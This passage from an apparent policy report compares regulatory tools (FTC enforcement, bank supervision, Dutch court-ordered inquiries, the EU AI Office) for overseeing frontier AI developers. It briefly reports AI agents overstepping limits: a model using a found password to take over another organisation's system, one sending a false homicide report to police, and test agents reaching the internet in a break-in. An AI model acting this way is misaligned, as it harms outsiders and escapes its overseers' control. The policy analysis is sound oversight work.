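As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson had opposed the Rytr settlement. He argued that punishing the maker of a general-purpose tool because customers might use it to deceive people stretched the FTC's authority, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. His two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own agents.

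Proving harm to consumers is the bigger difficulty. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits did not outweigh the injury. Poor security can meet this test. The FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers took the card details of more than 600,000 guests, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the agency had the authority to do so.

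The known AI incidents have affected far fewer people. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) describes one in which an early Anthropic model found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's data. In another, an Anthropic model sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Both are alarming, but a court might not call the injury to consumers substantial. The FTC would have to rely on the word "likely" and argue that running such tests on a system connected to the internet exposed many people to serious harm.

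### Can a broken safety pledge count as deception?

In a deception case, the FTC must show that the company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It does not have to prove actual harm. It can apply the test to promises that no law required, and has often done so with privacy policies. It also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary schemes for protecting Europeans' data. Most had let their registration lapse, which is much easier to prove than a failure to follow a scheme's rules.

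A developer could therefore face a deception charge over a safety pledge, even if the pledge is only "morally" binding, as Trump described the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Much depends on the wording, because a statement like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. But suppose a company's website says "We test our most capable models on machines with no internet access." That is a factual claim, and the FTC has a good case if the company leaves it up after its staff have seen agents reach the internet.

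The company could answer that it intended to keep the promise when it made it. That defense is stronger for a plan, such as hiring an auditor next year, than for a statement about what the company does now. A developer can also withdraw a pledge, and section 5 probably would not prevent this if the developer told customers clearly.

It could be harder to show that customers cared about the pledge. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but a company can contest this. A student who uses a chatbot for homework may never have heard of the pledge. The FTC can also protect business customers, though, and a bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts could well have chosen the supplier for its safety record. A promise repeated in sales material would be much easier to use against a developer than one made only to the president.

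If the FTC won, the likely remedy would be an order lasting about 20 years. It would prohibit further false claims about safety and probably require regular checks by an outside assessor. The FTC has sometimes gone further in settlements. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had built with pictures from users it had misled, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A frontier developer would almost certainly go to court rather than agree to delete a model. After LabMD's victory, the FTC would also have to spell out exactly what the company must do.

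A breach of that order could bring a fine of up to $53,088 per violation, at the rate set in 2025, so the maximum total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. If one false statement stayed on a website for a year and the court counted each day as a violation, the maximum would be about $19 million. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers, it would be about $5.3 billion.

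Facebook paid its fine almost eight years after it first settled. A frontier developer would release many models in that time, and the first order might describe safety tests that nobody uses any more. State consumer laws often allow fines for a first violation, so the eight states that sued OpenAI in October could win a penalty before the FTC can ask for one.

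## Bank supervision: permanent access and the power to remove managers

Congress lets American bank examiners read a bank's files and examine its affairs as a matter of routine, without a complaint, vote or suspicion. Thresholds apply later, when an examiner has found a problem and the regulator must decide whether to criticise the bank in private, bind it with an order, ban one of its managers or end its deposit insurance.

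Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, supervises many state-chartered banks. These two agencies together supervise nearly 3,700 institutions, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve supervises other state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks.

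### Examination without suspicion

Examiners visit a small bank every 12 to 18 months, but they are at the largest banks almost continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people reading internal reports and questioning managers at each of the eight most important banking companies.

Examiners visit every bank, so a visit does not imply that they suspect wrongdoing, as with routine inspections of chemical plants. Examiners also keep their findings confidential, and a bank is not allowed to publish its own rating, so an examination does little harm to the bank's reputation.

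Lawyers call this a "visitorial" power, and only the supervisor has it. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending data because he suspected racial discrimination. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state could sue a national bank for breaking state law, but that its attorney general could not demand the bank's records on his own authority. State officials therefore have to go to court to get records that an OCC examiner can request directly.

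### From a private criticism to the loss of insurance

Section 1818 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code contains the formal powers. The milder steps come from the regulators' own practice, and the first two rows of the table give the tests the OCC and FDIC have used since November 2026.

| Step | What it takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness | The bank may ignore it |
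| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm, or a substantive breach of banking law | The board must see it and the bank must correct it |
| Poor rating | The examiners' judgment of the bank's finances and management | Closer scrutiny and obstacles to expansion |
| Written agreement | The bank's consent | Promises the regulator can enforce |
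| Cease-and-desist order | Charges, a hearing and a finding of an unsafe practice or a violation | Binding after 30 days |
| Temporary order | Charges, and probable harm before the hearing ends | Binding at once |
| End of deposit insurance | A hearing and a decision by the FDIC's board | Existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years |

Examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). At the end of 2024, only 66 of about 4,500 insured banks were rated 4 or 5. A bank that will meet the same examiners next year usually has good reason to fix the problems they criticize.

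With a cease-and-desist order, the regulator can make a bank end a practice, compensate customers, sell assets, hire qualified managers or stop growing. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts that customers never asked for, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's total assets, with the bank's consent. The cap lasted more than seven years.

Once a regulator has served charges on a bank, it can issue a temporary order if waiting for the hearing would probably lead to insolvency, a large loss or harm to depositors. The bank has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend the order. The regulator can also issue a temporary order if the bank's books are so incomplete that examiners cannot work out its financial condition. That order can require the bank to repair its books, or to stop whatever caused the gaps, before anyone has shown a loss. A similar rule for AI developers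 would let a supervisor act because test logs were missing, without having to prove what was in them.

Ending a bank's insurance is much slower. The FDIC's board must make the decision itself, after warning the bank's main regulator and giving the bank a hearing. Customers would probably leave as soon as they heard, so threatening a large working bank with this would risk causing the collapse the FDIC wants to prevent. The authority that granted a bank's charter can also close the bank, which is how most failures end.

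### Removing a director or officer

Regulators can remove individuals as well as restrain banks. In testimony to the Senate, Lin (2023) traced this power to an argument that bank governance could not be left to shareholders alone, because they might pursue profit at the public's expense. Congress has revised the power after several banking crises, most recently in 1989.

Under section 1818(e) the regulator must prove something from each of three groups, which the FDIC treats in its enforcement manual as separate grounds:

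- misconduct, such as breaking a law or a final order, taking part in an unsafe practice, or breaching a duty of loyalty or care to the bank
- an effect, meaning that the bank has lost money or probably will, that depositors' interests have suffered or could suffer, or that the person has gained from the misconduct
- culpability, meaning personal dishonesty, or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety

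A loan officer who lends the bank's money to her brother's failing company and takes a share of it has breached her duty, gained from the breach and acted dishonestly, so the regulator can prove all three elements. If she had made the same loans through poor judgment, the bank might lose just as much, but the regulator would probably fail to prove culpability unless she had carried on after warnings.

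The power applies to directors, officers, employees, controlling shareholders and some outside contractors. The regulator serves a notice setting out the facts, and a hearing normally follows 30 to 60 days later. Anyone who does not attend is treated as having consented to removal. A removal order takes effect 30 days after the regulator serves it, and the person can appeal to a federal appeals court.

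To suspend someone during the proceedings, the regulator must separately conclude that the bank or its depositors need the protection. The suspended person then has ten days to ask a federal judge for a stay. A South Korean official whom the National Assembly impeaches gets neither safeguard. But the American suspension has no fixed time limit and lasts until the regulator drops the charges or issues a final order.

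A regulator can also suspend someone charged with a serious crime of dishonesty, if keeping that person in post may threaten depositors or public confidence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which concerned the president of a small bank in Iowa. The FDIC had suspended him without first holding a hearing, but a grand jury had already found grounds to charge him, and the law entitled him to a prompt hearing afterwards.

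A person removed from one bank may not work for any insured bank or credit union, or for the agencies that regulate them, unless both the regulator that issued the order and the one responsible for the new employer agree in writing. This may hurt a career banker more than a fine would.

Regulators seldom use this power against senior executives. Lin and Menand (2022), in *The Banker Removal Power*, found that the Federal Reserve had never removed a senior executive from any of the major banks that had admitted repeated lawbreaking. The OCC did ban John Stumpf, the former head of Wells Fargo, for life in 2020, but more than three years after he had resigned. The legal test for removal partly explains this. A chief executive several levels above the misconduct can plausibly say that nobody told him, and a regulator can more easily accept a large payment from the bank than prove what one person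 knew.

### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 findings and no order

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of many technology start-ups and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen many of its problems before it failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. Examiners had criticised its liquidity planning in late 2021 and its board's oversight in the spring of 2022. That August they downgraded the bank and began to draft a memorandum of understanding, a private written agreement on what it had to fix. They had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later.

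The review, led by the Federal Reserve's vice chair Michael Barr, attributed part of the delay to a change of policy after 2018. Staff told his team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching conclusions. Michelle Bowman, a fellow governor, objected that Barr had published the review without letting the other governors examine it first. Barr also had an interest in blaming the policy, which was his predecessor's. Whatever the policy's effect, examiners who could read any of the bank's documents took more than half a year to draft an agreement that needed only the bank's signature.

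### Credit Suisse: powers used and powers missing

Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, had also intervened repeatedly at Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, before the bank collapsed and was forced into a sale to its rival UBS in March 2023. FINMA's account, published in December 2023, lists 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022, which produced 382 points that the bank had to address. FINMA rated the risk as high or critical for 113 of those points. Since 2012 it had also completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals.

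FINMA concluded that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It could order changes, confiscate profits, bar people from senior posts and withdraw a licence, but it could not fine a bank. It also wanted a senior managers regime like Britain's, under which each top executive is accountable for a defined part of the business. Without one, a regulator trying to ban an executive must first establish who was responsible for what.

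A regulator explaining a failure has an interest in blaming the law. In 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised FINMA's own decision to let Credit Suisse hold less capital from 2017 than the ordinary rules required. American regulators could already impose fines when Silicon Valley Bank failed, and it made no difference. The case for a senior managers regime is stronger than the case for fines, because it addresses the difficulty of proving personal responsibility, which also makes section 1818(e) hard to use against chief executives.

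### When may an examiner criticise a bank?

American regulators have since made it harder for examiners to object to what they find. The OCC and FDIC proposed new rules in October 2025 and finalized them in August 2026, effective 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rulemaking but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) describes.

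Section 1818 lets regulators act on an "unsafe or unsound practice" but does not define the phrase. Some courts had relied on a definition given to Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new rule, the conduct must be imprudent and must have caused material financial harm, be likely to cause it if the conduct continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For a matter requiring attention, the harm need only be reasonably expected in foreseeable conditions. Any concern that does not meet that standard becomes an observation. Examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank acts on an observation, or to turn it into a formal criticism merely because the bank has ignored it.

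The agencies' main reason was that examiners had spent too much effort on policies, paperwork and other matters with little bearing on whether a bank would fail. Supporters also complained that examiners were making policy in private, one bank at a time, and some hoped that giving examiners less discretion would stop "debanking", in which banks close the accounts of customers they think regulators dislike. The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million a year. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC published its internal manual on matters requiring attention for the first time.

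Opponents replied that a supervisor who waits until harm is likely will often act too late, and that weak procedures can be an early sign of losses. The OCC and FDIC answered that their experience did not support the point about procedures, and that the lower test for matters requiring attention would have let examiners criticise Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates during 2022. This is plausible, but examiners had already made 31 findings against the bank. One could equally argue that so many findings obscured the two or three that mattered, which would support the agencies. The rule does not speed up the slow move from a criticism to an order.

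A fixed test of likelihood also ignores the relative costs of wrongful and missed sanctions. Suppose a needless criticism costs a bank $1 million in staff time and consultants, while the flaw, if real and uncorrected, would cause a failure costing $200 million. If correcting the flaw would prevent the whole loss, the criticism is worth making once the chance that the flaw is real reaches about 0.5 per cent. Commenters raised low-probability disasters of this sort. The agencies had asked whether to define "likely" by a minimum percentage, giving 10 and 51 per cent as examples, but they decided against setting one and said only that the harm must be more than speculative. They did allow somewhat for scale by counting a smaller loss as material at a larger or riskier bank.

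The agencies left individuals out of the new definition, and existing case law still governs their removal. A single employee's misconduct would rarely threaten a giant bank's finances, so under the new definition the employee could have escaped a ban and behaved the same way at a smaller bank.

### Wills's proposal for AI developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should oversee these companies much as they oversee banks. He defines supervision as wide powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. Parliament or Congress would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision.

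Developers would first send regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and find out about models that a company uses but has not released. At first they might mostly pass good safety practices between developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to the system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

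The argument for supervision is that nobody knows which rules will make sense in three years and many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so detailed rules could hold back useful products and miss the real danger. Supervisors can watch, learn and tighten their demands later. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that this discretion is itself a risk. He would allow it only where no other form of regulation would be adequate, the stakes outweigh that risk, and supervision could be effective.

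He also warns that supervisors may come to see things as the company does, a problem known as capture. The risk grows when the company can offer them several times their salary. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found its examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised, even though regulators had understood banking for decades. Wills hopes that public service and real authority will attract good people despite the pay. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a body funded by developers, which could pay market wages. But each developer would also get a seat on its board, which could make capture more likely.

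Discretion creates uncertainty for developers too. A company may not know what its supervisor will accept until it has built the product, and an overcautious or biased official could delay a model for no good reason. The OCC and FDIC wrote their new definition partly because banks had complained about such discretion, after roughly sixty years without a definition. An AI supervisor would probably face pressure to write one much sooner.

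An AI supervisor's files would be a target for hackers and foreign governments. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had read emails containing highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. Stolen details of a bank's bad loans could embarrass the bank or move its share price, but a stolen account of how to get round a model's safeguards might help someone misuse the model at once. An AI supervisor would therefore do better to read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and keep no copy.

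### What banks have that AI developers lack

A bank cannot open without a charter, and few customers would use one without deposit insurance. Regulators can therefore make permanent access a condition of doing business. American AI developers have trained models for years without needing a general licence, so a legislature would have to create the condition that Wills's scheme relies on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers licences that a regulator could revoke, as in finance, and, where no licence exists, keeping a developer's products off the market. A market ban would not have covered the prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

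Banks also have a public safety net. The government stands behind their deposits and the central bank lends to them in a crisis, so the public has an obvious claim to see how they run their business. The German court in the Neue Heimat case likewise relied on the company's public funding and tax relief. Frontier developers generally have no guarantee like the banks'. But as Wills points out, governments supervise nuclear plants and airlines mainly because an accident would kill people. Danger to outsiders is a good enough reason for supervision, even without a safety net. The safety net does give the state more leverage over banks, because they depend on it.

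American courts might also object to access without suspicion. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because the hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The court recognized an exception for only a few closely regulated industries, and software is not among them. A law on AI developers would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it let them contest a demand quickly before a judge, although they could use this to delay every examination.

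Bank examiners can also measure financial quantities, such as a bank's capital relative to its loans, and the new American definition of harm uses only such quantities. AI supervisors have no comparable measure of how close a model is to being dangerous. Showing that harm is "likely" would be hard for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so copying the 2026 banking rule into AI law could leave supervisors with complete access but few concerns they were allowed to raise.

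Supervision can begin without a statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks, which legislators only later made binding. The embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could be a similar start. But AI developers do not depend on one another as nineteenth-century American banks did. Those banks had a strong reason to submit to supervision, because a bank expelled by its clearing house could no longer easily settle payments with the others.

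The removal power would need the most rewriting. Suppose Congress copied section 1818(e) and a regulator tried to remove an OpenAI manager over the July break-in. The "effect" test counts losses to the institution, harm to its depositors and personal gain, but the main victim was Hugging Face, an outside company. The regulator would have to argue that OpenAI had damaged itself, so a sensible law would count harm to outsiders instead. Culpability would be even harder to prove. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand in early July how far the agents had gone, and that failure is neither dishonesty nor, on its own, continuing disregard for safety. A manager who had known since May that agents were reaching the internet, and had let the tests go on, would be much more likely to be removed.

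## The Dutch Enterprise Chamber: court-ordered inquiries into private companies

In the Netherlands, a shareholder, a trade union or a public prosecutor can ask the Enterprise Chamber to send investigators into a private company, even one that holds no licence and has never taken public money. The Enterprise Chamber is a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in which business experts sit alongside the judges. If the investigators' report shows mismanagement, the court can dismiss directors, annul their decisions or even dissolve the company.

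The rules on inquiries are in Articles 344 to 359 of Book 2 of the Dutch Civil Code. An early version dates from the 1920s. A 1971 reform created the Enterprise Chamber and let unions and prosecutors apply for an inquiry.

### Who can ask for an inquiry

Shareholders need a minimum stake to request an inquiry. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2023), an explanatory memorandum to a bill before the Dutch lower house, gives the thresholds that applied at the time. In a company with issued capital of up to €22.5 million, applicants needed 10 per cent of the capital or shares with a nominal value of €225,000. In a larger company, they needed 1 per cent of the capital or, if the company was listed on a stock exchange, shares with a market value of €20 million.

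Nominal value is the amount printed on a share, and it can be far below the market price. Suppose a listed company has 100 million shares that trade at €50. If each has a nominal value of €1, the issued capital is €100 million and applicants need only €20 million of shares. If each has a nominal value of one cent, the issued capital is only €1 million, the 10 per cent rule applies, and applicants need shares worth €500 million. Most of the experts the justice ministry consulted in 2018 wanted to stop companies from using a low nominal value to keep shareholders out. The bill gave listed companies a separate test, which took effect in January 2025.

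The company itself can apply for an inquiry, and so can a union with members on its staff. The Advocate General, a senior prosecutor at the Amsterdam court, can apply in the public interest. According to Global Law Experts, a directory of lawyers, this is possible only in exceptional cases. While preparing an application, the Advocate General can appoint experts to gather information, and the company must show them its books.

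The one per cent threshold is much lower than the quarter of the Bundestag needed to force a German inquiry, but meeting it only entitles shareholders to request one. The judges still decide whether the suspicion justifies an inquiry, so they will refuse a shareholder who has a grievance but no evidence.

### From doubt to mismanagement

| Decision | What the applicant must show | What the court can order |
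|---|---|---|
| Immediate measures | Well-founded reasons for doubt, on a provisional view, and a need to act now | Suspension of a director, a temporary director, transfer of shares to an administrator |
| Inquiry | Well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or conduct | Investigators, who write a report |
| Final measures | Mismanagement, on the basis of the report | Dismissal of directors, annulment of decisions, temporary transfer of shares, dissolution |

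The investigators can read the company's records and question its directors and staff. The company pays for the inquiry, up to a limit that the court sets. The parties and the court receive the report, but the public normally does not.

An applicant must make a new request for final measures after the report is released. The Civil Code does not define mismanagement. In a 1990 case about Ogem, a bankrupt Dutch conglomerate, the Supreme Court described it as conduct that violates elementary principles of responsible business, so an ordinary commercial mistake is not enough. The applicant does not have to prove that a director was dishonest or persistently reckless, whereas an American regulator must prove this before removing a bank manager. But the Enterprise Chamber cannot fine anyone, and a director it dismisses may immediately take a job at another company.

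The court may not dissolve a company if that would be against the interests of its shareholders or employees or the public interest.

### Measures before findings

Suspending a chief executive before an inquiry requires much the same evidence as ordering the inquiry. The applicant must also show that the company's condition or the inquiry requires immediate action, and the court must weigh the interests of everyone involved. The court cannot impose a measure without a request, but it may choose a different measure from the one the applicant had in mind, according to *Provisional measures*, a guide by the Dutch law firm AMS Advocaten. Measures lapse if the court refuses the inquiry, or if nobody asks for a finding of mismanagement after the report. Otherwise they can last as long as the proceedings, and the law sets no fixed time limit.

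Critics say immediate measures often decide the dispute. Suppose two shareholders each own half of a bakery and can't agree on anything. The court appoints a third director with a casting vote, who sells the loss-making shop over one shareholder's objections. By the time investigators could report, the dispute is over and neither shareholder wants to pay for an investigation. Many cases end roughly this way, without a finding of mismanagement.

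For the bakery's staff, that may be the best outcome available. Speed is also a large part of the procedure's appeal. In 2021 the Enterprise Chamber received 113 petitions under the inquiry rules and gave 179 decisions (one case can produce several), according to the Tweede Kamer memorandum. A separate procedure specifically for shareholders to buy each other out led to only 15 rulings that year. Experts told the ministry that shareholders who can no longer work together still prefer the inquiry.

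The risk of error is greater when the measure affects a large transaction. In May 2007 an investors' association persuaded the Enterprise Chamber to stop ABN AMRO, then one of the largest Dutch banks, from selling its American subsidiary LaSalle for $21 billion without a shareholder vote. The Supreme Court overturned the measure ten weeks later, but by then it had complicated a takeover battle for the whole bank.

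### Nexperia: suspended within hours

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. On 1 October 2025 several of his fellow directors asked the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry and for his immediate suspension.

The main allegation was a conflict of interest. Hennis (2025) reports in *Nexperia* that Zhang had told Nexperia to order €200 million of goods from a Chinese company he controlled. In the court's provisional view, Nexperia did not need the goods and could not use them, and the orders were meant to cover the other company's losses. Nexperia had also promised the Dutch state to set up a supervisory board but had not done so. Shortly before the application, Zhang had moved to dismiss a fellow director and other senior managers.

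The court granted the request within hours, before Zhang or Wingtech knew about it. It suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director with a casting vote and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the owner kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information. Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked* (2025) reported that the measures stayed in force after an emergency hearing on 7 October.

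Hennis, an Amsterdam lawyer, writes that the Enterprise Chamber had never before granted such measures without hearing the other side, and that doing so may conflict with the rights to a fair hearing and to property. The court answered that Nexperia was in immediate danger and that it had to freeze the situation for a few days until it could hold a proper hearing. A six-day delay is defensible, because Zhang could have used that time to complete transfers that no later ruling would reverse. The months that followed are harder to justify on this ground, since the court took 133 days from the suspension to decide whether to order an inquiry.

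### The minister's separate order

On 30 September 2025, the day before the directors applied, the economics minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. It was the first use of the act since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The minister feared that Zhang was moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company of his own, and that Nexperia's European chip production would soon disappear.

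The order let the minister block decisions that threatened production or know-how in Europe. He insisted that it was not a takeover. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he described the state as a supervisor, with ordinary production continuing as before.

The two procedures depended on each other in practice, although the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs has described them as legally separate, one protecting the public interest and the other the company's. The state joined the court case as an interested party to explain its order. The court cited that order, together with new American export restrictions, as a reason why Nexperia was in danger. When the minister suspended his order on 19 November, he said the court's measures made him more confident that he could do so safely.

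Wingtech appealed a week later, objecting to the state's role and to rulings made "in a single day", according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. Court papers gave some support to the company's suspicion that politics played a part. They showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to leave before Nexperia could escape the export restrictions. That is good reason to examine the timing, but it does not account for the €200 million of orders.

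### What happened to the chips

On 4 October China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Some manufacturers ran out of chips and stopped production, and Honda was among those that stopped making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Nexperia's Chinese arm said the company's Dongguan plant had packaged and tested the chips for about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

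China began to allow exports again after a deal with the United States, but by then the company had split in two. The Chinese arm complained that the head office had stopped sending it silicon wafers, and the head office replied that the Chinese arm was ignoring its instructions. By September 2026 the Chinese arm was getting wafers elsewhere, while the Dutch side was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

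It is hard to say how much of this damage the court caused. China's restriction came four days after the minister's order and three days after the suspension, and Beijing's public complaint was about the order. An inquiry without the minister's involvement might have provoked a milder response. The minister, however, believed that without intervention Europe would have lost its last factories for this type of chip. If he was right, that loss would have been much larger than a few weeks of shortages.

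The court's measures bound the Dutch holding company and its shares, but they gave the new director little control over a factory in Dongguan whose managers preferred to follow Wingtech.

### Where the case stands

The court ordered the inquiry on 11 February 2026 and kept the measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, and saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues. According to the law firm CMS, the investigators are also looking at how the board made decisions and dealt with the Dutch government. The court said inquiries often take more than six months.

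Wingtech and Nexperia are also suing each other. In May Wingtech brought a claim in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and in August a Chinese court froze about $320 million of assets. Nexperia has sued Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam for $2 billion, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). On 2 November the court in Dongguan prohibited Nexperia from selling shares, assets or patents.

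The Enterprise Chamber responded on 11 November with further measures, ordering Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims within seven days and not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), citing Wingtech's filings, reports that most of the obligations carry penalties of €5 million per violation or per day, capped at €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total. Wingtech would therefore reach the cap for one obligation after twenty days of defiance, and defying it for longer would add no further penalty. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

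The same ruling lets the court's appointees sound out investors who might buy a minority or majority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech calls their plans expropriation. The appointees deny this and say they are not currently preparing the sale of a majority stake.

By mid-November 2026, more than thirteen months after Zhang's suspension, the court had made no finding of mismanagement. Even if it made one, the Civil Code would let it transfer shares only temporarily. If the appointees brought in a new majority owner before then, an immediate measure would have led to a more lasting change than the final sanction allows. Nexperia may well need new owners to survive, but that outcome would give critics of immediate measures a very strong example.

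### Shareholder inspection in Germany and Delaware

German and Delaware law give shareholders ways to investigate a company, but neither combines them with the power to remove its managers. In Germany, if a shareholders' meeting refuses to appoint a special auditor, holders of 1 per cent of the capital, or of shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court to do so. They need facts that suggest dishonesty or a gross breach of the law or the company's articles, which is a stricter test than the Dutch "reasons to doubt". The auditor can only report findings. In Delaware, a stockholder with a single share can get company documents to investigate wrongdoing, but must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it, which the state's courts call the lowest possible burden of proof. The stockholder gets no investigator and normally uses the documents to prepare a lawsuit. Since the law changed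 in 2025, the documents have mostly been formal ones such as board minutes and papers given to the board.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. A stockholder in either company could probably find out what its board was told about a break-in, but not read the test logs unless someone had shown them to the board.

### A public-interest applicant and a frontier developer

The Dutch Advocate General cannot ask for an inquiry into OpenAI or Anthropic, because the procedure covers only Dutch legal entities. A Dutch subsidiary would qualify, but it is unlikely to hold the relevant records. The procedure is more interesting as a model for the jurisdictions where developers are incorporated.

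If Delaware had had the Dutch law in July 2026, its attorney general could have pointed to the gap between what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May and what its leaders understood in July. That gap is a well-founded reason to doubt how the company was run, and a court would probably have ordered an inquiry. The investigators could have read the logs that members of Congress requested but did not get. As an immediate measure, the court could have appointed an outside director with a veto over tests on machines connected to the internet.

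Political motives would matter less than at the Federal Trade Commission. An attorney general facing an election might apply for an inquiry for political reasons, but a judge would decide whether to open it, and another official could not close it by dismissing the judge.

A public applicant is necessary because the other possible applicants have reasons not to apply. Large investors would lower the value of their own shares. Employees with shares are more promising because they know where to look, and under the Dutch rules a group holding €20 million of stock in a listed developer could apply together. But they would risk their jobs and savings.

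The main weakness of the Dutch procedure is that its test concerns the health of the company. The Advocate General can request an inquiry only in the public interest, but the court then decides whether the company was badly run. A well-organised developer could make a great deal of money by releasing a dangerous model and still pass that test. A legislature that copied the procedure would have to make serious danger to outsiders a ground for both an inquiry and final measures.

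Existing law in the developers' home countries provides parts of the Dutch procedure. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, but has no equivalent way to have investigators appointed first. (State attorneys general have additional influence over OpenAI because a non-profit controls it.) In France, where Mistral AI is based, the public prosecutor can ask a court to appoint an expert to report on particular management decisions. The British government can appoint inspectors to investigate a company and then ask a court to wind it up in the public interest.

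Any country that tried this would face the problem the Dutch court met in Dongguan, which is that managers outside a court's reach may keep operating independently. Nexperia's Chinese arm needed months to find new wafers, but an employee with the right access could copy a trained model to another country in hours. An American court would be in a stronger position than the Dutch one because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and most of their staff in the United States, but it would need to secure the models before the company learned of the application. This is a reason to allow the first measures without a hearing, as the Enterprise Chamber did, provided that the hearing follows within days.

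## The EU AI Office: information requests, model evaluations and fines

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered, whereas the Dutch court can only investigate Dutch companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office in Brussels, has been able to demand documents from companies covered by the Act, test their models, order a model off the market and impose fines. By early December the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information but had taken no further action.

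The AI Office uses these powers to enforce two sets of duties. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which include most frontier models. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

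### From an alert to a fine

| Step | Who decides | What it takes | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | A stated purpose and legal basis | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for not answering, or for a misleading answer |
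| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Insufficient documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | The same, for refusing access |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | The Commission | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | The same, for ignoring it |
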